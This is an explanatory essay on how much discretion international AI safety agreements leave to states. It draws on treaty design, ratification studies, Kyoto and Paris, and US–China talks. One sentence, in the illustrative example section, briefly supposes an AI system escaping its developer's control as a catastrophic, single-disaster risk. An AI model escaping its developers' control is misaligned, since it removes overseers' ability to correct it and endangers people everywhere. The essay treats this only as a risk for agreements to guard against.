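# How much discretion international AI safety agreements should leave to signatories

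## What discretion in an international agreement is, and where AI agreements leave it

In an international agreement on AI safety, governments make promises to one another about the risks of artificial intelligence, such as to test powerful models, limit the computing power used to train them, or keep a human in charge of certain weapons. Discretion is the freedom the agreement leaves each state to decide what it must do, when, and whether it has done it. Every agreement leaves some discretion. International law has no police force and few courts that a state cannot avoid, so a government that dislikes an agreement can usually stay out, and negotiators who want it to join often accept looser terms.

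Specialists in arms control, trade and environmental law have long argued over whether that trade-off is worthwhile. The debate is newer in AI, where governments have been signing declarations since 2023 and have only just begun to ratify treaties.

### One duty, five openings

Suppose thirty governments each agree to "test dangerous models before release". No treaty contains this wording, but it sounds firm, and it is the kind of commitment people have in mind when they call for an AI treaty.

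The wording of an agreement can leave signatories discretion by being vague, which means that nobody can say quite where a category ends and opposite readings are both plausible. One government may call a model dangerous if it gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon, while another may wait until a model has actually hurt somebody. "Release" could mean only a public launch, or it could include use inside the company that built the model. A "test" could be six weeks of work by outside experts or an afternoon's work by a junior official.

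A treaty can define all three words to everyone's satisfaction and still let each government decide how much it has to do. The 2015 Paris climate agreement works roughly this way, with each country setting its own emissions target.

Agreements can also give states ways out of a duty. An exception excludes some cases from the start, and military models are the obvious candidate. An escape clause lets a state suspend the duty under stated conditions without leaving the agreement. A withdrawal clause lets a state leave the agreement, usually after a notice period.

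Somebody also has to judge whether a state has complied. If the agreement names no inspector, court or committee to do this, each government decides for itself whether, for example, a two-day test of a model was enough. Some clauses are explicitly self-judging, which means that a state satisfies their conditions simply by saying that it does.

A state's discretion also depends on what happens to it when everyone agrees it broke its promise. The other states might cut it off from shared test results or restrict its access to chips, or they might only issue a statement of concern. A government that expects only a statement has nearly as much freedom as one that never promised anything.

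Tight wording in one of these places does little to limit discretion if the wording in another is loose. For example, a precise definition of "dangerous" will probably constrain a government very little if the agreement also exempts anything that government considers vital to its security.

### Signing is not joining

A state becomes a signatory when it signs a treaty, which normally shows that it approves the text and may go on to join. It becomes a party when it later ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in the legislature, and so accepts it as legally binding. A few treaties bind on signature alone. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory that has not ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This duty is limited and would not oblige a signatory to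 test any AI models.

Even ratification may bind nobody for a while, because most multilateral treaties take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human rights treaty sponsored by the 46-country Council of Europe, opened for signature in September 2024 and had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It enters into force about three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three are by member states, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. The European Union ratified in May 2026, but it is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the total of five but not towards the three required from member states. In June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed Canada, Israel and Japan as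 having signed but not ratified.

The word "member" can blur the difference further. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. More countries followed two weeks later, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

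But a country becomes a founding member by signing. China, the host, was the first to ratify, and its legislature voted to do so only on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government published its decision to accept the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, so at least two of the 38 have agreed to be bound.

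Many AI agreements are political agreements, which diplomats usually title declarations or statements. These create no duty in international law, so a government can ignore one without breaking the law, though it may suffer some embarrassment. They appeal to governments because they are faster to adopt than treaties. A US president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate for a formal treaty but can endorse a declaration without a Senate vote.

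### Obligation, precision, delegation

In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal describe three dimensions on which an agreement can be hard or soft, only one of which is legal force. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds states. Precision is how exactly the rules define what states must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority states give a third party to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes, and possibly make further rules. An agreement can be high on one dimension and low on the others.

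Existing and proposed AI agreements vary in both obligation and precision. The Council of Europe convention will legally bind its parties, whereas the statement that about 60 governments endorsed at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 is not binding. The convention is much weaker on precision. Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* notes that states can choose "legislative, administrative, or other measures" to carry it out, which covers almost anything a government does. The only highly precise examples are draft treaties that researchers have written and no state has signed. Some of these ban any training run above a fixed number of arithmetic operations.

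The members of the World AI Cooperation Organization are delegating technical work to a new international body. The RCC, an association of communications authorities from post-Soviet states, lists the body's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source software. None of these functions would let the organisation examine a dangerous model or rule that a member had broken a promise.

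It is not clear that the agreement contains a safety promise that a member could break. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the organisation is to ensure that AI develops "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary attaches no duty to this aim, such as testing AI systems, reporting accidents or limiting what members may build. The articles of the treaty may still contain such a duty. But the foreign ministry's spokesman, whom Cao and Sun quote, described the organisation's focus as practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries, which does not sound like a treaty with safety duties that the summary left out.

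The five openings fit these dimensions fairly well. Loose wording and self-chosen levels lower precision, escape clauses and exits lower obligation, and the lack of a judge means low delegation. Consequences fit less well, because much of the punishment in international affairs comes from other states acting on their own, whatever the treaty provides.

### The lawyer's catalogue

Legal scholars have catalogued discretion in more detail, under the name "flexibility". Laurence Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* sorts flexibility devices by the stage of a treaty's life at which they operate, and by whether one state can use them alone or the parties must act together.

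Before a treaty takes effect, a single state can enter a reservation, which excludes or changes a clause for that state, or make a declaration about how it will apply the text. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it made a declaration on how the treaty applies to private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Negotiators can also agree together to phase duties in, split a treaty into parts, or provide that nothing binds until certain named states have ratified. The last option would matter a good deal for AI, since a government may hesitate to slow its own developers unless its main rival is bound too.

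Once the treaty is in force, a single state can use escape clauses and self-judging exclusions, while amendments and special terms for developing countries require the parties to act together. Helfer also classes delegation to courts and international organisations as collective flexibility. A court takes discretion from the individual state, but it also allows the treaty to adapt to cases the drafters never imagined. Helfer warns that a tribunal may read a treaty so expansively that the parties end up with heavier duties than they agreed to. At the end of a treaty's life, one state can withdraw, or all of them can suspend or terminate it.

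Those devices are all formal, but Helfer also lists informal ones that aren't written into the treaty. A government can interpret an ambiguous term in its own favour, withhold its funding, stop attending meetings, or not comply. The parties can also collectively stop applying a treaty that formally remains in force. Some scholars defend non-compliance as a safety valve that keeps a treaty alive under strain. Strict drafting therefore can't firmly limit discretion over the testing duty, because a government with no formal way out may still run a poor test.

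How the formal and informal devices interact is less well understood. Helfer finds that scholars have made more progress on how negotiators design the clauses than on how parties behave afterwards. He cites the lawyer Richard Bilder, who observed in 1981 that agreements need fewer other protections if they are short-term, narrow or easy to leave. For example, a government might accept a very exact testing duty for three years but refuse the same duty for thirty.

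### What exists

The table lists the main international texts on AI as of December 2026. The last column gives a judgement about where each text would make it easiest for a state to do very little.

| Agreement | Date | Members | Legal force | Where most discretion lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | 2023 | More than 50 states | Political | Level: each state picks its own measures |
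| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Political | Wording: shared concerns, hardly any duties |
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 | March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Recommendation | Wording: encouragement to act |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Political | Level: risk thresholds left for later |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Opened September 2024 | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Binding on parties once in force | Level: each party picks its own measures |
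| US–China understanding on human control of nuclear weapons use | November 2024 | 2 | Political | Judgement of breach: no way to check |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60, without the US or UK | Political | Wording: broad priorities |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | Signed July 2026 | 38 founding members, at least 2 of which have ratified or accepted | Binding on parties once in force | Wording: safety as an aim, no published safety duty |

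Six of the eight agreements are not legally binding. The other two are treaties that are or will be binding, but one lets each party choose its own measures and the other has no known safety duty. No binding AI treaty yet has both an exact safety rule and an outside body to judge compliance.

### Why full compliance can mean nothing

Three measures of an agreement's success are easy to confuse. Participation is how many states join and whether they include the ones that matter most. Depth is how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Compliance is whether states do what the agreement requires.

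A treaty in which 193 states promised not to train an AI model on the Moon before 2030 would have universal participation and, very likely, perfect compliance. Its sponsors could truthfully call it the most widely obeyed AI agreement in history, but it would have zero depth and make nobody safer.

Real cases of compliance without any change in behavior are harder to spot. If a country's law already requires companies to test dangerous models for four weeks, and it joins a treaty that requires the same, it complies from the first day without changing anything. The treaty might still do some good later if it stops a new government from repealing the law. A second country that tests for one week might join a treaty that requires ten and manage only six. It is in breach, but it has added five weeks of testing, while the first country has added none.

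In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may keep their treaties because the treaties require little of them, and that more demanding ones would need more enforcement. They were answering scholars who had concluded from states' generally high compliance that enforcement matters little. For the same reason, a high compliance rate is weak evidence that an AI agreement works, unless somebody can show what its members would have done without it.

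### Two answers

One view is that loose terms encourage states to join, and that members can tighten them later. Helfer describes flexibility provisions as insurance policies, because a government that is unsure how a treaty will affect it is more willing to join if it can adjust its commitments or leave if the treaty turns out badly. A flexible treaty may also be more likely to survive under pressure, since a party in difficulty can use a lawful way out instead of breaking the rules. Once they have joined, governments can learn how testing works, build some trust and agree to further commitments.

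The opposite view is that loose terms let states claim credit for doing nothing. Helfer also explains that if escape is easy, governments will use it whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and others, expecting this, will see less reason to comply themselves. Daily Sabah reported that Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert who took part in drafting the Council of Europe convention alongside civil society groups, complained that the text had been "watered down" into broad principles.

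Suppose ten countries each release one dangerous model a year. If a strict treaty requires ten extra weeks of testing per model and four countries join, it adds 40 weeks of testing a year. If a loose treaty requires one extra week per model and all ten join, it adds 10. If the ten later raise the requirement to five weeks and nobody leaves, their treaty adds 50 weeks a year, more than the strict one.

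Over twenty years the strict treaty delivers 800 weeks of extra testing. The loose treaty, tightened after *t* years, delivers 10*t* + 50(20 − *t*), which is 1,000 − 40*t*. The two are equal at *t* = 5, so the loose treaty delivers more testing if its members tighten it sooner than that, but only 200 weeks if they never do. Counting weeks also gives every model equal weight, which would overstate the strict treaty's benefit if the most dangerous models came from the six countries that stayed out. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which states a looser text would bring in, and how soon, if ever, they would agree to tighten it.

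## Whether looser commitments bring in more states

Ratification records only partly support negotiators' common assumption that every added demand will reduce a treaty's membership. The assumption is reasonable in theory, and numerical targets do seem to deter some states. But monitoring and dispute procedures often don't, at least in the mild forms that most treaties contain, and treaties that offer states help tend to have many more members.

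### Why depth might cost members

A treaty that requires more is harder to join. A government may have to change its laws, it has less room to react when circumstances change, and everyone can see when it fails to comply. If the treaty deals with a shared problem, countries also have a reason to stay out. For example, a country that refuses to cut its pollution still benefits from the cleaner air that results from the members' cuts.

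In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett modeled how the temptation to free-ride affects environmental agreements. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, he predicted that either many states would sign an agreement and promise very little, or a few would sign and promise a lot. In his model, free-riding is so tempting that an agreement with more than three members is unstable. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, point out that many real agreements have far more members. Either the model leaves out something that makes states join, or those agreements require very little.

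Cheating is the other worry, and it grows as commitments deepen. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom give the example of two countries that each charge 100% tariffs and agree to lower them. Each would gain by cheating while the other complies, so the agreement holds only if the victim can retaliate for long enough to wipe out that gain. A 5% cut requires a threat of two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts require longer retaliation, and even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the numbers they chose, but the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the deal as the cuts deepen.

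This gives the organisers of a deep treaty a reason to admit only states that will rarely need to cheat. They could then set a higher standard for the smaller group, with stronger penalties. Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution, as a warning against being less selective. Its negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased. But Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states have to choose between a large membership and a serious agreement.

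### Different duties for different states

The same three researchers gave a stronger argument for small clubs in 1998, using a voting model. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates it with eleven states ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. The members vote on a single limit, and the result is the limit that the middle member prefers, so each reluctant state that joins loosens it for all the others. If only the first five states join, the limit is the one state three prefers, which is much lower than the one state six would prefer if all eleven joined.

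Gilligan replies that this happens only because everyone has to accept the same limit. If three countries share a lake and two are keen to clean it up, letting those two pollute more would not win over the third. The third country wants to keep its own factories running and would be happy to see its neighbours' factories close, so it makes more sense to offer an easier target to that country alone.

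He tests this in a bargaining model with five states. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit of pollution each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5. A treaty that includes the fifth reduces it to about 2.2, although the fifth state only has to cut its emissions by a third. The broader treaty is also deeper because the fifth state's cut makes a tougher deal worth accepting for the original four, who together emit about 0.8 units instead of 1.5.

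Gilligan acknowledges that the fifth state in his numerical example would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from everyone else's cuts. It joins only because the model assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts, which is rarely how real treaties work. The model also assumes that everyone knows how much each state can bear. In practice, governments know their own circumstances best and have good reason to understate what they can bear.

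His result still suggests that the trade-off should be worst where members need one common rule, such as a shared currency, and mildest where they can take on different amounts of the same work. Asheim and Holtsmark reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009). In their model, an efficient climate agreement can include every country if governments care enough about the future, which is a demanding condition for politicians who face an election in two years.

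Timing may also matter. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states face the trade-off in their first trade deal, when their preferences differ most, but expect no trade-off in follow-up deals. AI negotiators are mostly still working on first deals.

### An illustrative example

Suppose ten states each host one AI developer. A loose treaty attracts all ten, and each reduces the risk from its developer by 1 unit. A strict treaty attracts only four, and each reduces that risk by 4 units. A mixed treaty of the kind Gilligan favours gives the same four states the strict duty and the other six the loose one.

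| Treaty | Total reduction | Developers taking at least 1 unit of care | Developers taking at least 3 units of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: ten states cut 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Strict: four states cut 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Mixed: four cut 4, six cut 1 | 22 | 10 | 4 |

If the harms simply add up, the strict treaty reduces risk by 16 units and the loose one by 10, assuming the outsiders carry on as before. But if strict rules push business from the four members to the six outsiders, and each outsider becomes 1 unit riskier, the strict treaty's net reduction falls to 10, the same as the loose treaty's.

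Now suppose that any developer without adequate safeguards will eventually cause a disaster that reaches everyone. All ten developers then have to be careful enough, and the total amount of care no longer matters. If 1 unit of care per developer is enough, the loose treaty prevents the disaster, but the strict one doesn't because six developers remain outside it. If each developer needs 3 units, the loose, strict and mixed treaties all fail.

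It matters whether an unrestrained developer will cause the disaster or only might. Suppose each has a 5% chance of causing it in a given year, independently of the others, and each unit of care lowers that chance by one percentage point. The chance of at least one disaster that year is then about 40% without a treaty, 34% with the loose treaty, 29% with the strict one and 25% with the mixed one. The strict treaty still reduces the risk more than the loose one because small independent risks nearly add up. The possibility that one developer could cause the disaster is therefore not enough to justify getting everyone to join, however loose the terms. Outsiders must also be very likely to cause it, and a modest safeguard must be enough to stop them.

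The harms from voice-cloning fraud, fake news footage and unfair decisions by medical or lending software are mostly cumulative, so four countries that clean up their own markets do some good whatever the other six do. A model that could help a novice make a pandemic virus is closer to the single-disaster case if its developer publishes it for download, because anyone in the world can then use it and nobody can recall it. A system that escapes its developer's control would be similar. Cyberattacks fall between the two, since each attack does its own damage but a single widely copied tool can produce thousands of them.

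The example treats all ten developers as equally dangerous, which is unrealistic. Only a few countries host frontier developers. If the four strict members include all of those countries, the absence of the other six adds little to the worst risks, at least until their developers catch up.

### Ratifications of 211 environmental treaties

Environmental law offers a direct test of the trade-off. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that any country could join. They recorded each agreement's features and its number of ratifications by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. They then estimated how strongly each feature was associated with more or fewer ratifications, controlling for the agreement's age, its subject and whether it dealt with a global public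 good.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
| Use of an existing secretariat | −16% | No |

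Treaties with quantified targets tend to have fewer members, as pessimists would expect. Monitoring and enforcement provisions are not clearly linked to lower membership, though they should be if states feared them. Treaties with dispute settlement tend to have more members, perhaps because states that join want some protection against partners who misread the rules. Most of that gain comes from clauses that send disputes to an outside body such as the International Court of Justice. Elaborate procedures within the treaty make no significant difference.

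The secretariat result surprised the researchers, who had expected small countries to value a secretariat's help. They suggest the reason may be that treaties with their own secretariats are more ambitious. When they dropped the protocols and kept only the 143 stand-alone treaties, the secretariat effect was no longer statistically significant, but the findings on targets, disputes and assistance held.

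An increase of 648% means about seven and a half times as many ratifications, but that figure should not be read as the effect of financial assistance alone. Drafters are most likely to offer poor countries money when they need them to join, so the expected membership may explain the assistance as well as the other way round. But assistance had a stronger effect among the poorest countries, which suggests that it causes some of the increase.

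Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments need not weaken global treaties to attract members, which slightly overstates what their data support. The study compares different treaties at one date, so it cannot show what would have happened if a particular treaty had been drafted without its target. Its coding is also yes or no, so a treaty that requires a 1% cut in pollution scores the same as one that requires 90%. The study therefore measures precision much better than depth. Nor can the coding identify Gilligan's mixed treaty, since a target that applies to a few members counts as a target for the whole treaty.

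The coding matters most for monitoring and enforcement. A committee that reads national reports scores the same as a team of inspectors that can enter a factory, and Bernauer and colleagues accept that many of the provisions may be nominal. Strong inspection powers may deter states that would readily ratify a treaty with weak ones.

Negotiators also remove the clauses that most worry states before anyone votes on them, and some of the hardest problems never lead to a treaty. The researchers therefore think their estimate of how much specific targets deter states is probably too low. If the true figure is worse than 30%, strict treaties could still make sense, but they would be harder to argue for.

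### Why other studies find different things

Spilker and Koubi had both worked on the 2013 study and reused much of its coding, but their result was gloomier. They tracked whether and when 160 countries ratified 220 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2000. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: quantified targets, monitoring and enforcement, and dispute settlement. In a given year, a country that had not yet ratified a treaty had about 24% lower odds of doing so if the treaty was hard than if it was soft.

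The two findings seem to conflict, since in the earlier study dispute settlement attracted members and enforcement did not reduce membership. Part of the explanation is that the later study puts targets and enforcement under a single "hard" label, so we can't tell whether the targets, the enforcement or the combination puts states off. The studies also measure different outcomes. The 2013 study counts how many ratifications a treaty had by a fixed date, while the later one estimates the chance of ratifying year by year and accounts for each country's wealth, political system and neighbours. Both results could hold if states take longer to join a hard treaty but still join eventually.

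Spilker and Koubi found that countries requiring a supermajority in parliament were clearly less likely to ratify, but that requiring a simple majority had no significant effect. They also found that a country is more likely to ratify when more countries have already joined. It may therefore be worth making some concessions to attract early members, as long as the treaty still has substance.

In *Agree to disagree?*, Kassab and Zaki (2025) studied ratifications of five climate-related agreements between 1995 and 2018 and found that, contrary to the usual argument, vagueness generally made countries less keen to ratify. Their explanation is that a government joins partly to bind the others, so it gains very little if the text is loose enough to let them do as they like.

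In their model, precision reduces membership only when governments differ greatly in their capacity to carry out a treaty, or when many have little capacity. When most have moderate or high capacity, precision attracts members. This is relevant to AI, where a few governments have staff who can test an advanced model and most have none. A precise testing duty might attract the first group but fail as a worldwide rule, unless the treaty also pays for training and equipment.

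The idea is more convincing than the statistics supporting it. The sample is only five agreements, each with its own history. The working-paper version, Kassab and Zaki's *Agree to Disagree?* (2020), also uses a circular measure. It calculates a country's vagueness score by multiplying each agreement's score by one if the country ratified it and by zero if it did not, then uses the result to explain whether the country ratified. Part of the link between vagueness and ratification may therefore come from how the score is calculated. The same doubt applies to the published article unless Kassab and Zaki rebuilt the measure for it.

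Arms control is closer to AI in some ways, because rivals care intensely about whether the other side complies. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, used a database of 128 arms control agreements to study the ratification gap, the share of signatories that never ratify. In its data, about a quarter of the states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty had not ratified it. The study found no significant link between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, or whether a treaty had two parties or many. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

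The study was done during a two-day research sprint and did not test how precisely the treaties were worded. More importantly, the gap between signing and ratifying leaves out every state that refused to sign. A strict treaty that ten states sign and all ten ratify has a gap of zero, while a loose one that a hundred sign and 75 ratify has a gap of 25%, despite having far more members. The study can therefore show that tough verification doesn't stop signatories from ratifying, but not whether it leads fewer states to sign.

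Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains most of the gap, and the finding on supermajorities supports this view. The US Senate, which needs a two-thirds vote to approve a treaty, rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Softer wording might have won over a few senators, but a change of government can undo whatever a treaty's drafters achieve.

International agreements might work less well for AI than for arms control because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules. Meta has withheld a model from the European Union, and in 2025 dozens of firms asked the EU to delay its AI Act. Neither episode shows a company leaving because of a treaty. But governments will worry that companies might leave, and that worry alone could keep some governments out of a strict agreement.

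The studies suggest that a precise target probably keeps some states from joining a treaty, or at least delays them. The evidence that monitoring deters states is weak, but few of the treaties studied have monitoring that would worry a government. Assistance is the most promising way to offset a demanding rule's effect on membership, and it leaves the rule intact.

### Kyoto and Paris

Climate policy is the closest thing to an experiment, because governments tried a tighter design and then a looser one on the same problem. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set negotiated, binding emission targets for industrialised countries and none for developing countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country must submit a target it chooses itself and make later targets stronger, but it has no legal duty to achieve them. Harstad (2020) notes that both agreements work in five-year periods, so the length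 of the commitments can't explain why their membership differs.

The Paris Agreement has more than 190 parties, about as many as the Kyoto Protocol's 192, but it requires every party to produce a target. Most Kyoto parties, including China and India, had none. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* credits Paris's looser commitments with bringing in more countries, but the increase was mainly in the number of countries with targets, not the number of parties.

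Gilligan recommends agreements that give different states different duties, and he cites Kyoto as an example. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. Kassab and Zaki use that refusal to illustrate how a precise text can cause trouble by making it obvious which states must act and which need not. Kyoto set a target for the United States but none for China. Unequal duties may be the efficient way to bring in reluctant states, but a legislature can easily see them as a bad deal.

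Kyoto's emission limits were precise but not especially demanding. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, thought them too generous, and argued that tightening them would achieve little unless a new treaty also enforced both participation and compliance. Canada ratified Kyoto, fell behind on its target, and gave notice in 2011 that it would leave.

The Paris Agreement has not kept all its members either. President Trump took the United States out in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Trump withdrew both times even though the agreement let the United States set its own target, change its policies and miss the target without breaking the treaty. Looser terms can't do much to keep a government that objects to the agreement itself.

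Progress on emissions has been real but disappointing. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report* projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments fully delivered their pledges. The Paris goal is well below 2°C. Governments had promised too little to meet it, and were doing less than they had promised. Many were also late in submitting new pledges, the one step they were legally required to take. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, but by the end of September only about 60 parties had submitted or announced one with an emissions target.

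On the other hand, projections in 2015 were for 3 to 3.5°C of warming. Some of the improvement since then came from cheap solar panels and batteries, and nobody can observe how much governments would have done without Paris. It is reasonable to think the regular pledges helped a little, but they do not show that countries joining on easy terms will tighten them fast enough.

Barrett blames the Paris Agreement's lack of incentives. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports his comparison with the Montreal Protocol on ozone. India joined that protocol in 1992, after its potential export market shrank and members offered to pay for cleaner chemicals. Shortly before Paris, India announced plans to double its coal production, and Barrett says the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders". India willingly joined both agreements, but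 only the Montreal Protocol gave it a strong reason to change its plans.

### A Paris Agreement for AI

Under an AI pact modeled on the Paris Agreement, each government would publish its own plan for managing the risks of AI, report on it and strengthen it every few years. Harvard International Review sees some promise in this. Governments regulate AI in very different ways, and a pact that let them keep their own systems would avoid years of argument about whose rules to adopt. It might also attract the largest AI powers, which could otherwise stay out, as the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. Competing governments might then get used to working together.

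The article acknowledges that countries can set feeble or impossible goals, and that members may hesitate to criticise each other for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. It also suggests that the United States and China are probably less willing to restrain themselves on AI than they were on climate. It reports that most experts who compare the two fields favour an international body to monitor AI, like the scientific panel that assesses climate change, rather than a treaty.

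Pledges under a Paris-style pact on AI would also be hard to compare. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in Norway and Nigeria, but if one country promises to "strengthen testing" and another to "promote responsible development", nobody can add the two together or tell which is doing more. The Paris Agreement depends mainly on public pressure, which needs a common measure to be effective. A pact that let states choose their targets but fixed the format for reporting would be much better than one that left both open.

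Self-set pledges also suit some risks better than others. Carbon emissions add up, so uneven national efforts still help. The same is true of AI fraud or unfair automated decisions. But if one badly secured model can cause a disaster everywhere, the weakest pledge matters most, and self-set pledges provide no minimum. Governments could add one, for example by requiring every member to prevent the release of models that have failed a particular test, and leave the rest to national choice. That would be close to the mixed treaty in the example, and some states would probably refuse to join because of the minimum.

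A five-year cycle can work for climate targets, but it would be far too slow for AI, where a plan for testing models can be out of date within months. Loose agreements also may not last long enough to be strengthened. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* describes a trade-off in which narrow, deep agreements last a long time and broad, shallow ones are short-lived. That result is theoretical and concerns problems such as climate change, but it raises doubts about signing a weak agreement now in the hope of improving it later.

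Early experience with AI treaties gives little sign that loose wording alone attracts many states. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which offers practical help to developing countries, attracted more signatories in four months than the Council of Europe's loosely worded convention did in almost two years. This fits the statistical finding on assistance, but China's diplomatic influence could explain much of the difference, and an organisation with no published safety duty is very easy to join.

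### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, goes further in *AI Dialogue with China*. It welcomes talks between the American and Chinese governments but warns against any binding commitments or measurable limits. It recommends a crisis channel, voluntary norms, and discussion of shared concerns, including AI in military systems. Its model is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

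R Street Institute concludes from two historical cases that limits favour whoever is willing to break them. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. Japan withdrew from the system in 1934 and began to build freely, while the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. After the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest germ weapons programmes in history. The institute thinks this is especially true of AI, because outsiders could not tell a compliant research programme from a cheating one.

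These cases are weaker evidence against precise commitments than they seem. The naval treaty had an exact, visible measure and appeared to work for about a decade. Japan left it openly, giving the two years' notice that the treaty required, so its rivals had time to respond. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors and no measurable limits. Its failure is a good argument against trusting a rival's word without verification, which governments would have to do under a voluntary norm.

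The R Street Institute is more convincing when it says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. A model's parameter count, roughly its size, is a poor guide to what it can do. Some draft treaties instead count the computing operations used in training, in an attempt to find a better measure. If every such measure fails, a precise limit on capability could easily do more harm than good.

Many possible commitments would not limit capability, however. A government that promises to report serious accidents, or to test whether models can help with biological weapons, gives its rival very little advantage if the rival breaks the same promise. The government may even want to do these things for its own protection. The danger of one-sided restraint is therefore a weak objection to duties to report, test or communicate, though it is a strong one to a cap on training.

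Talks are also easy to join because they require few commitments, but for the same reason they may achieve little. In September 2026 the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two presidents met again in November, President Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The talks at least include the two states that matter most, which no strict AI treaty has done. So far neither state has publicly accepted a limit that the other could check.

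## Vague, general and specific wording

Most of the ratification studies treat wording as a single scale from loose to tight. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, for example, recorded only whether a treaty contained a numerical target. But loose wording can be either general or vague. A ban on "vehicles" is general, but almost anyone can tell whether it covers a truck. A duty to take "appropriate measures" is vague, because two honest governments could argue for years about which measures are appropriate. The difference matters most when someone invents something the drafters never imagined, which happens often in AI.

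### Vehicles in the park

Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, explains how wording ages using the rule against vehicles in a park that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made famous in 1961. Suppose that a town council in 1885 bans "horse-drawn carriages" from its park. The rule is specific, and it clearly doesn't apply to a baby carriage. The motor car arrives a year later, and because it has no horse, people can drive it in the park until the council changes the rule. A general rule against "vehicles" would have applied to the car from the first day, because a car is a kind of vehicle.

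The council might instead have banned "unsuitable traffic", which is vague. The car's owner could argue that a car is suitable because it leaves no dung on the path, a parent with a pram could argue that it is unsuitable because it might kill somebody, and both arguments would fit the wording.

Generality is how wide a category is, and vagueness is how unclear its boundary is, so a rule can have either without the other. "Anything with wheels" is very general but has a fairly clear boundary, while "excessively large horse-drawn carriages" is specific but vague. In practice the two often occur together. Hart pointed out that even "vehicle" has doubtful cases, such as bicycles and roller skates. Drafters who choose a general word expect new inventions to fall clearly within the category.

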